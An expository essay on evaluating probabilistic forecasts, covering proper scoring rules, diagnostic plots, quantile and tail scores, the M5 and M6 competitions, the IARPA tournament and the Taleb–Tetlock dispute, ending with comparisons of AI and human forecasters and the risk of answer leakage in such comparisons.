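Evaluators often report the percentage improvement on such a benchmark as a "skill score". NOAA's skill score is 32%. Gneiting and Raftery caution that skill scores are generally improper even when the underlying score is proper. Murphy had shown that, for skill scores based on the Brier score, the gain from misreporting becomes negligible as the number of forecasts grows.

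### Three plots

A single score doesn't show why one forecast beats another, so Dimitriadis and colleagues recommend three plots. One of them, the reliability diagram, shows calibration by plotting how often the event happened against the stated probability. A calibrated forecast follows the diagonal. Ben's points lie on the diagonal, but Cara's point at 80% lies below it because the event happened 60% of the time when she gave that forecast.

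The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows discrimination. Suppose a user prepares for rain whenever the forecast is above 50%. With either Ben's or Cara's forecasts, the user prepares on 24 of the 30 wet days, a hit rate of 80%, and on 16 of the 70 dry days, a false alarm rate of 23%. The curve plots the hit rate against the false alarm rate for every threshold. Ben and Cara have the same curve because they rank the days identically. The popular "area under the curve" also depends only on this ranking, so it ignores calibration and is unsuitable as an overall measure.

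The Murphy diagram plots a forecast's average loss for users who act at different probability thresholds. A user who acts whenever the probability exceeds 20%, for example, treats a missed event as four times as bad as a false alarm. The area under the curve is the Brier score. If one forecast's curve is lower everywhere, that forecast is at least as good on every proper score. NOAA's forecast beats the Korean one in this way. The Dublin and Korean curves cross, with Dublin's forecast better for users with thresholds up to about 30% and the Korean one better for users with thresholds above 50%.

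### From events to quantities

For a quantity such as weekly sales, a forecaster can state quantiles. The usual score is the pinball loss. If q is the forecast of the quantile at level τ and y is the actual value, the loss is

τ(y − q) if y is at or above q

(1 − τ)(q − y) if y is below q

If a shop's forecast of the 90% quantile is 30 units and it sells 34, the pinball loss is 0.9 × 4 = 3.6. If it sells 26, the loss is 0.1 × 4 = 0.4. Raising the forecast by one unit lowers the loss by 0.9 when sales exceed it and raises the loss by 0.1 when they fall short. The average loss is therefore lowest when sales exceed the forecast 10% of the time, as they should for a 90% quantile. At the 50% level, the pinball loss is half the absolute error.

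An interval forecast is a pair of quantiles, and Gneiting and Raftery proposed scoring it by its width plus a penalty for each unit the outcome falls outside it. For an 80% interval the penalty is 10 per unit. An interval of 22 to 30 scores 8 if the shop sells 26 and 8 + 4 × 10 = 48 if it sells 34. *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* (Bracher, Ray and colleagues, 2021) explained scores of this kind to epidemiologists, whose shared forecasts take the form of intervals and quantiles.

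The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) covers a full distribution. With F(z) for the forecast probability that the outcome is z or less, it is

CRPS = ∫ [F(z) − 1{y ≤ z}]² dz

The term 1{y ≤ z} equals 1 if the outcome was z or less and 0 otherwise. The expression inside the integral is the Brier score for the event "sales are at most z", and the CRPS integrates this score over all z. The CRPS also equals twice the pinball loss averaged over all quantile levels.

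Suppose the forecast gives probabilities of 25%, 50% and 25% to sales of 20, 25 and 30 units, and the shop sells 30. F is 0.25 between 20 and 25 and 0.75 between 25 and 30, so the CRPS is 5 × 0.25² + 5 × 0.75² = 3.125 units. For a point forecast of 25, the CRPS is the absolute error, 5 units. If the shop sells 25, the point forecast scores 0 and the distribution scores 0.625. If the stated probabilities are right, the distribution has a lower, and therefore better, average score than the point forecast, 1.875 compared with 2.5.

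*The M5 uncertainty competition* (Makridakis, Spiliotis and colleagues, 2022) describes a contest that used the pinball loss to score forecasts for 42,840 series of Walmart sales. Teams forecast nine quantiles for each series, from the 0.5% to the 99.5% level. The organisers scaled the losses as in MASE, averaged them over the nine levels and weighted the series as in the M5 accuracy contest.

Chen, Gaba and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating quantile forecasts in the M5 uncertainty competition*, examined performance separately at each quantile level and each level of aggregation, and compared the results with theoretical predictions. A calculation shows why it is useful to separate the quantile levels. If sales follow a normal curve and the forecasts are perfect, the four outermost of the nine quantiles contribute only about 9% of the total expected loss. If a team then puts its 99.5% quantile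 where the 97.5% quantile belongs, sales will exceed it five times as often as stated, but the team's total expected loss will rise by only 0.3%. A retailer that uses high quantiles to avoid running out of stock could easily miss this error if it looked only at the overall score.

### M6: forecasts and investments

The M6 competition tested forecasts of financial markets in real time, in 12 four-week rounds from March 2022. Makridakis, Spiliotis and colleagues (2023) report the results in *The M6 forecasting competition*, which appeared in the IJF in 2025. The competition covered 50 US stocks and 50 exchange-traded funds. For each asset, teams gave the probability that its return would fall in each fifth of the 100 returns, ranked from lowest to highest. They also submitted a portfolio.

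The organisers used the ranked probability score (RPS), a version of the CRPS for ordered categories. It adds up the probabilities from the lowest rank upwards, does the same for the outcome, and averages the five squared differences. A forecast that gives rank 5 a probability of 1 scores 0.2 if the asset finishes in rank 4 and 0.8 if it finishes in rank 1.

A team with no information could give every rank a probability of 20%, making its running totals 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1. If the asset finishes in rank 1, the outcome's running total is 1 at every rank, and the score is (0.64 + 0.36 + 0.16 + 0.04 + 0) / 5 = 0.24. The scores for ranks 2 to 5 are 0.12, 0.08, 0.12 and 0.24. Ties aside, each rank contains 20 of the 100 assets, so the average score is 0.16 whatever the market does.

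Only 38 of the 163 teams that took part from the start beat 0.16, and only three did so in all 12 rounds. Even those 38 teams were overconfident. Ranks to which they gave a probability above 30% came up less often than forecast, and the gap widened as the forecast probability rose.

Forecasting skill was almost uncorrelated with investment results, which the organisers measured as a portfolio's return divided by its volatility. The correlation between the two scores was 0.04 across the 138 teams whose forecasts differed from the benchmark. Only 11 of the 163 teams beat both the forecasting benchmark and an equally weighted portfolio of all 100 assets, and none of the 11 improved on the forecasting benchmark by more than 2.2%.

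The near-zero correlation is weak evidence that accurate forecasts are worthless to investors. Few teams beat 0.16, and they did so by very little, so there was hardly any forecasting skill to turn into profit. The RPS also gave all 100 assets equal weight, while a portfolio could depend on a handful. Many teams did not base their investments on their forecasts, and a year is a short time for separating investment skill from luck.

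### Rare extremes

Forecasts can score well on average over thousands of ordinary days and still be badly wrong about floods and storms. Scoring only the days on which disaster struck would favour a forecaster who predicted disaster every day. Ólafsdóttir, Rootzén and Bolin (2024) note in their IJF paper *Locally tail-scale invariant scoring rules for evaluation of extreme value forecasts* that multiplying a proper score by a weight that depends on the outcome makes it improper. A weighted CRPS avoids this by putting the weight inside the integral, for instance by integrating only over values of z above a flood level.

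Their main concern is averaging scores over places where extremes differ in size. They simulated yearly maximum water levels for Lake Michigan–Huron, where the scale parameter, which sets the spread of the maxima, is 0.395, and for Lake Superior, where it is 0.175. One model overstated the scale by 50% at Lake Superior and had the correct value at Michigan–Huron, while the other did the reverse. The relative errors were equal, so each model should have scored better about half the time. But the weighted CRPS strongly favoured the model that was right about Michigan–Huron, where the maxima vary more.

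Ólafsdóttir and colleagues recommend dividing the error by the forecast's own spread. To stop forecasters from lowering their scores by exaggerating the spread, the formula adds half its logarithm. Without the tail weighting, and with lower scores being better, it is

scaled CRPS = E|X − y| / E|X − X′| + ½ log E|X − X′|

Here X and X′ are independent draws from the forecast distribution, and E is the average over them. The tail version counts only the part of each distance that lies above the threshold. With this score, the two lake models outperformed each other about equally often, except at very high thresholds.

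When Ólafsdóttir and colleagues applied the scores to real data on yearly maximum rainfall in the northeastern United States, the scores agreed on the best model, in which the frequency of extremes varied with temperature. On air pollution in the Italian region of Piedmont, the ordinary and weighted CRPS favoured one model and the scaled tail score favoured the other. As with MASE, whether scaling is fair depends on the purpose. Ólafsdóttir and colleagues argue that towns build for their local conditions, so relative accuracy matters equally everywhere. They accept that scale dependence is sometimes preferable, as it might be when adding up damage over a whole region.

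A forecaster can also try to improve the calibration of the tails when training the model. In *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models*, also in the IJF, Wessel, Schillinger and colleagues (2026) define tail calibration by two conditions. Outcomes must exceed a high threshold as often as the forecasts imply, and the outcomes above the threshold must be distributed as forecast. For example, a tenth of them should fall in the top tenth of the forecast distribution above the threshold.

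Wessel and colleagues tested three models that forecast wind speeds three days ahead at 124 UK weather stations, using a threshold of 12.5 metres per second. The models were a simple regression, a neural network version of it, and a generative network that produces samples of possible wind speeds. When trained on the CRPS alone, all three were fairly well calibrated overall but unreliable above the threshold. They also trained each network 100 times with different random starting points. The 100 versions had almost the same CRPS, but their tail calibration varied widely, so the average score could not be used to identify which ones would be unreliable in strong winds.

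The researchers then added a second term to the training objective, either a direct penalty for poor tail calibration or the weighted CRPS. The table shows the improvement on new data compared with training on the CRPS alone. Negative numbers mean performance got worse.

| Model | Added term | CRPS | Overall calibration | Tail calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression | Tail penalty | −4.8% | −187% | +65% |
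| Regression | Weighted CRPS | −0.1% | −14% | +45% |
| Neural network | Tail penalty | −0.1% | −16% | +2% |
| Neural network | Weighted CRPS | −0.1% | +10% | +49% |
| Generative network | Tail penalty | −1.0% | −42% | +57% |
| Generative network | Weighted CRPS | −0.2% | +1% | +49% |

The weighted CRPS offered the better trade-off, improving tail calibration by almost half in every model with a negligible loss of overall accuracy. The direct penalty improved tail calibration more in two of the models, but with a greater loss of overall performance. The −187% change in the regression's overall calibration is less serious than it looks, because the error was small to begin with and tail calibration improved by more in absolute terms. Winds above 12.5 metres per second made up about one observation in 40 and do not necessarily cause damage. Wessel and colleagues wanted to study higher thresholds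 but had too few observations.

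## Scoring people and AI systems on questions about real events

Rain can be measured with a gauge, but the organisers of a forecasting tournament have to define what counts as a naval clash or an economic collapse. Before anyone can usefully put a probability on "a clash in the South China Sea", the organisers must specify the navies involved, the number of casualties, the deadline and the source used to judge the outcome. Two people who expect the same events can give different probabilities, and get different scores, because they interpret these resolution criteria differently.

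### From daily forecasts to a score

IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, ran a tournament on forecasting real events from 2011 to 2015. The IJF paper *Crowd Prediction Systems* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2024) describes how the winning team, the Good Judgment Project, scored its forecasters.

Half of the questions stayed open for more than 82 days, and forecasters could revise their answers as often as they liked. The project calculated a Brier score for every day, carrying each person's latest forecast forward, then averaged the scores over days and over questions. For the days before a person's first forecast, and for questions the person skipped, it filled in the average score of the active forecasters in the same group. Its version of the Brier score adds the squared errors for "yes" and "no", so it runs from 0 to 2 and is double the version that runs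 from 0 to 1.

Suppose a question is open for ten days and the event happens. Dana joins on day 3 with a forecast of 40% and moves to 80% on day 7. She scores 0.72 on each of the first four days and 0.08 on each of the last four. If the active forecasters averaged 0.50, her score for the question is

(2 × 0.50 + 4 × 0.72 + 4 × 0.08) / 10 = 0.42

Giving forecasters the average score on questions they skip removes most of the reward for answering only easy ones, although someone who expects to do worse than average on a question still gains by skipping it. The project also invited the top 2% of each group to become "superforecasters" the following season, and a prize for rank weakens the incentive for honesty that a proper score provides. A forecaster in the middle of the ranking has little to lose from an extreme forecast and might reach the top if it proves right.

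Raw Brier scores on different sets of questions are not comparable, because some questions are easier than others. On the 0-to-1 scale, a forecaster who correctly gives an event a 60% chance has an expected score of 0.24. One who says 90% when the true chance is 95% has an expected score of 0.05, which is better even though the forecast is less accurate.

A difficulty adjustment estimates how hard each question was from the scores of the forecasters who answered it. In an invented example where lower scores are better, a group of people scores 0.10 on questions from 2024, and an old AI model scores 0.13 on the same questions. On questions from 2026, the old model scores 0.16 and a new model scores 0.12. The people's raw score is 0.02 better than the new model's. But the people beat the old model by 0.03 and the new model beat it by 0.04, so the new model leads by 0.01 after adjustment.

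### Markets, polls and superforecasters

In the tournament's last season, four groups answered the same 136 questions, so their scores needed no adjustment. Two groups traded in a prediction market with play money, where a contract paid $100 if the event happened and a price of $30 implied a probability of about 30%. The other two worked in teams and stated probabilities in "prediction polls". An algorithm combined their forecasts, giving more weight to recent forecasts and to people with good records. The table gives the Brier score of each group's combined forecast, on the 0-to-2 scale.

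| | Ordinary forecasters | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Market | 0.215 (404 people) | 0.173 (122 people) |
| Team polls | 0.203 (430 people) | 0.156 (139 people) |

The superforecasters' scores were about 21% lower, although their groups were less than a third the size of the ordinary groups. The whole advantage came from discrimination, since the ordinary groups were about as well calibrated. Even with only two teams of superforecasters (24 to 28 people), the simple mean of their forecasts had an average score of 0.176, compared with 0.228 for the simple mean of the ordinary teams' forecasts.

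Polls beat markets by 0.015, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.13), and Atanasov and colleagues call the result a tie. With a standard error of 0.010, the 95% confidence interval runs from a lead of about 0.005 for markets to about 0.035 for polls, so polls could still have a sizeable advantage. The project also did not assign superforecasters to the two systems at random. Of the 107 who could choose, 85 chose polls.

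Part of the gap came from the algorithm, which pushed the polls' combined forecasts away from 50%. At the strength used for superforecasters, it changed a combined forecast of 80% to 86%. When Atanasov and colleagues applied the same correction to the superforecasters' market prices, the market's score improved from 0.173 to 0.161, close to the polls' 0.156.

The scores identified lasting differences between people. Among ordinary forecasters, the correlation between rankings in consecutive seasons was 0.38 in polls and 0.20 in markets, where one large bet can decide a trader's results for the season. These correlations are well above zero, but low enough that luck accounts for much of a single season's ranking.

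### The dispute over what yes-or-no scores measure

A forecaster can have a lasting skill that is of little use to anyone making a decision. Nassim Taleb, a former options trader who writes about extreme events, has pressed this objection in the IJF. Taleb (2019), in *On the Statistical Differences between Binary Forecasts and Real World Payoffs*, begins from the premise that a yes-or-no question has two outcomes, while the harm from a war or a market crash has no practical upper limit. If X is the size of the loss and K the threshold in the question, the expected loss from cases above the threshold is

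K × P(X > K) + ∫ P(X > x) dx, with the integral running from K upwards

The first term is the probability of the event multiplied by the loss at the threshold. The second term becomes relatively unimportant at high thresholds when extremes are mild, but not when the distribution has a "fat tail". In a common model of a fat tail, the probability of exceeding x is proportional to x to the power −α, so a smaller α means worse extremes. For α above 1, the full expected loss is α/(α − 1) times the first term. If α is 1.16, which corresponds to 20% of people owning 80% of the land, the full expected loss is more than seven times the first term.

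Taleb also gives an example in which a forecaster loses money despite a correct forecast. A fund earns 1 − x² each day, where x is the size of that day's market move, and it predicts that the average move over a week will be below 1. If the market moves by 1 on five days and does not move on the other two, the average is 0.71 and the fund gains 2. If it does not move for six days and moves by 5 on the seventh, the average is again 0.71, but the fund loses 18.

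Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo (2020), in *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables*, extended the argument to pandemics. They put α for pandemic deaths below 1, which makes the theoretical average infinite. They called the use of tournaments to assess such risks a "masquerade" and recommended extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that models tails directly.

Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers of the Good Judgment Project, with Yunzi Lu, answered this second paper in *False Dichotomy Alert* (2022). They say the project never set out to assess tails. IARPA wanted better probabilities from its analysts on questions that would resolve soon, and the question writers chose events they thought had a 10% to 90% chance of happening.

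They defend such questions by separating the analyst's job of estimating probabilities from the policymaker's job of deciding how many false alarms to accept. Greater accuracy helps however many the policymaker accepts. In their illustration, which uses rough values for skill, a policymaker who wants to catch half of all real threats must accept false alarms in 16% of harmless cases with superforecasters and 31% with ordinary forecasters. They add that precaution also depends on probabilities, because without them nobody can dismiss far-fetched stories, such as one about a particle collider destroying the world. They concede that their methods probably help less as events become rarer, and that nobody knows how quickly the benefit shrinks.

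In their rejoinder *The Probability Conflation*, Taleb, Richman and colleagues (2023) argue that a small error in a probability can correspond to an enormous error in the size of the loss. If α is 0.5, for example, the loss that has a 0.5% chance of being exceeded is four times the loss that has a 1% chance. Expected harm can also rise as probability falls, if extreme cases become less frequent but much worse. They conclude that skill at predicting the probability provides "no information" about the expected harm. They also ask for proof that refining the estimated chance of a conflict from 15% to 17% would affect any practical decision.

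The mathematics is sound, but the claim of "no information" is too strong. The expected loss above a threshold equals the probability of crossing it times the average loss when that happens. If the average loss stays the same, doubling the probability doubles the expected loss. The probability is misleading only when the average loss moves in the opposite direction, as in Taleb's examples. When α is below 1, the model's expected loss is infinite whatever the probability, but the population limits how many people a real pandemic can kill, so the real expected loss is finite.

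Tetlock and colleagues offer little evidence that better probabilities improve decisions. They ask what a prudent US president would have done in 2019 if intelligence briefings had raised the estimated chance of a pandemic from 1% to 10%. The case is hypothetical, and 1% lies well outside the range in which superforecasters have demonstrated their accuracy.

Asking about many thresholds would answer part of Taleb's objection, since the CRPS is a Brier score added up over every threshold. But the highest thresholds would still produce almost no events to score. If an event has a 1% chance of occurring on each of 300 independent questions, there is a 5% chance that it never occurs. If it never occurs, a forecaster who always says 0.01% would score slightly better than one who correctly says 1%.

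### Questions that nobody can score for decades

The problem is worst for human extinction, where no forecaster can build up a record. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) call ordinary tournaments "misaligned" with such questions because feedback is slow and good short-run indicators are hard to find. The Forecasting Research Institute nevertheless ran a tournament on them from June to October 2022, with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report the results in the IJF paper *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*.

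Participants answered short-run and long-run forecasting questions, explained their reasoning and had incentives to persuade one another. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median expert gave a 20% chance of a catastrophe (the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years) by 2100 and a 6% chance of extinction. The median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%.

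Experts and superforecasters differed most over AI. According to *The Economist*'s summary, quoted in Digital Watch's *Why are superforecasters more optimistic than experts on the AI apocalypse?*, the median AI expert gave a 12% chance of a catastrophe caused by AI and a 3% chance of extinction, while the median superforecaster gave 2.1% and 0.38%. Both groups changed their estimates little after four months of discussion.

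These medians are fragile. Readers of the announcement pointed out that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, which has long campaigned on existential risk, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The question's wording may matter even more. In a separate survey of the public, estimates of extinction risk were about a million times lower when people gave odds, such as "1 in 1,000", instead of percentages. Nobody has shown how large this effect is for experts or superforecasters.

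By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the probabilities each group had given to the AI progress that occurred. The first three rows are tests for language models.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
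| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI, the superforecasters more than the experts. If the four results were independent, all four together would be about 65 times as likely under the experts' probabilities as under the superforecasters'. But all four depended on the same rapid improvement in language models, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than to four.

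The experts did worse than the superforecasters on clean energy. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. The two groups were almost equally accurate across all resolved questions. Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat a no-change forecast or a simple extrapolation of the trend, partly because many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not happen.

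The results do not settle who is right about extinction. The correlations between short-run accuracy and estimates of long-run risk were all close to zero. The experts forecast AI progress more accurately, but those forecasts were about capabilities, and a person can expect rapid progress without expecting it to kill everyone.

Researchers have therefore looked for scores that do not require an outcome. One of them, reciprocal scoring, rewards people for accurately predicting another group's forecasts. Suppose the experts' median probability that AI will cause human extinction by 2100 is 3%. A superforecaster who predicted a median of 2% scores better than one who predicted 10%, and both can be scored before 2100. The method assumes that each group expects the other to work hard at finding the truth, so a participant's honest estimate is also a good guess at the other group's answer.

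Hadshar, writing with the Forecasting Research Institute, reports that people who predict others' forecasts well also tend to be more accurate on short-range questions, but it is unclear whether this extends to long-range ones. In the 2022 tournament, the best predictors of other people's views gave lower estimates of every risk, and people with strong fears about AI overestimated how worried others were. Their overestimate may reflect poor judgement about AI, or only about other people. A participant who knows that the other group disagrees can predict its median perfectly whatever their own view, and two groups that share a mistake can both get excellent scores.

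The other substitute is coherence, which Mellers, Baker and colleagues (2017), in *How generalizable is good judgment?*, define as consistency with logic and the axioms of probability. If someone thinks extinction by 2050 is more likely than extinction by 2100, an evaluator can identify the mistake without waiting for either date. Ho, Budescu and Himmelstein (2025) propose in the IJF to use such tests to identify good forecasters. Coherence tests can expose careless reasoning, but they can't show which of two coherent forecasts is better, such as a 3% chance of extinction with a 97% chance of survival or a 0.38% chance with 99.62%.

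### AI forecasters

An early IJF comparison, *Humans vs. large language models* (Abolghasemi, Ganbold and Rotaru, 2025), tested 123 people and five language models, including GPT-4 and Llama 2, on forecasting retail sales. The models did not consistently beat the people, and both groups made larger errors when products were on promotion. The study used absolute percentage error, which favours low forecasts. Its models date from 2023, so the results provide little evidence about current systems.

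In more recent work outside the journal, Karger, Bastani and colleagues created ForecastBench to test AI systems on a standard set of questions about future events. The questions come from prediction markets and regularly updated data sets.

*LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds, reports that in early 2026 superforecasters still led the best AI systems by 0.017 on ForecastBench's difficulty-adjusted Brier score. The best AI score had improved from 0.117 to 0.102 in a year, and at that rate AI would reach parity in November 2026. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI had probably reached parity already. Superforecasters had expected AI to win by 2028, earlier than any other group in a survey quoted in Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*. The median expert had said 2030 and the median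 member of the public 2033.

The human forecasts in the comparison date from 2024, and the first superforecaster sample answered none of the same questions as the models that led in early 2026. The result therefore depends on the difficulty adjustment, which needs other forecasters who answered questions in both periods. If those are old AI models whose knowledge has gone out of date, they will do badly on recent questions. The adjustment will then overestimate how hard those questions were and overrate the new models that answered them.

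Metaculus, a forecasting platform, compares people and AI systems on the same questions. In summer 2026 its professional forecasters scored 0.26 points per question more than the top bots, with a p-value of 0.935. This is not evidence of a difference, but it does not prove that the two groups are equal. If the test was an ordinary two-sided one, these figures imply a standard error of about 3.2 points and a 95% interval from 6 points in the bots' favour to 6.5 in the professionals'. Metaculus bases its points on the log score, and 6.5 points is roughly the difference between assigning 80% and 75% to what happened. To show that two forecasters are practically equal, an evaluator has to state beforehand how large a gap would matter, then collect enough questions for the whole interval to lie within that gap in either direction.

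AI systems can also score too well because they had access to the answers. A model tested on past events may have been trained on news reports of the outcomes, or its search tool may return pages written afterwards. Suppose a model has a Brier score of 0.117. If leaked answers gave it perfect forecasts on one in eight questions of average difficulty, its score would fall to 0.102, a drop equal to the year of progress on ForecastBench. Researchers can prevent this by asking only about events that have not yet happened, but they then have to wait for the results.

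An AI system's score is harder to interpret when the system can see market prices. The company Cassi entered two versions of its system in ForecastBench, one of which compared its forecast with the market price, where there was one, and reconsidered if the two were far apart. That version scored almost 0.01 better than the other, a gain of more than half the lead that superforecasters then held. The improvement helps anyone who only wants a good forecast, but part of the credit belongs to the traders who set the price. An evaluator who wants to know what the AI system adds should score the market price as a competing forecast and report results separately for questions that have no market.
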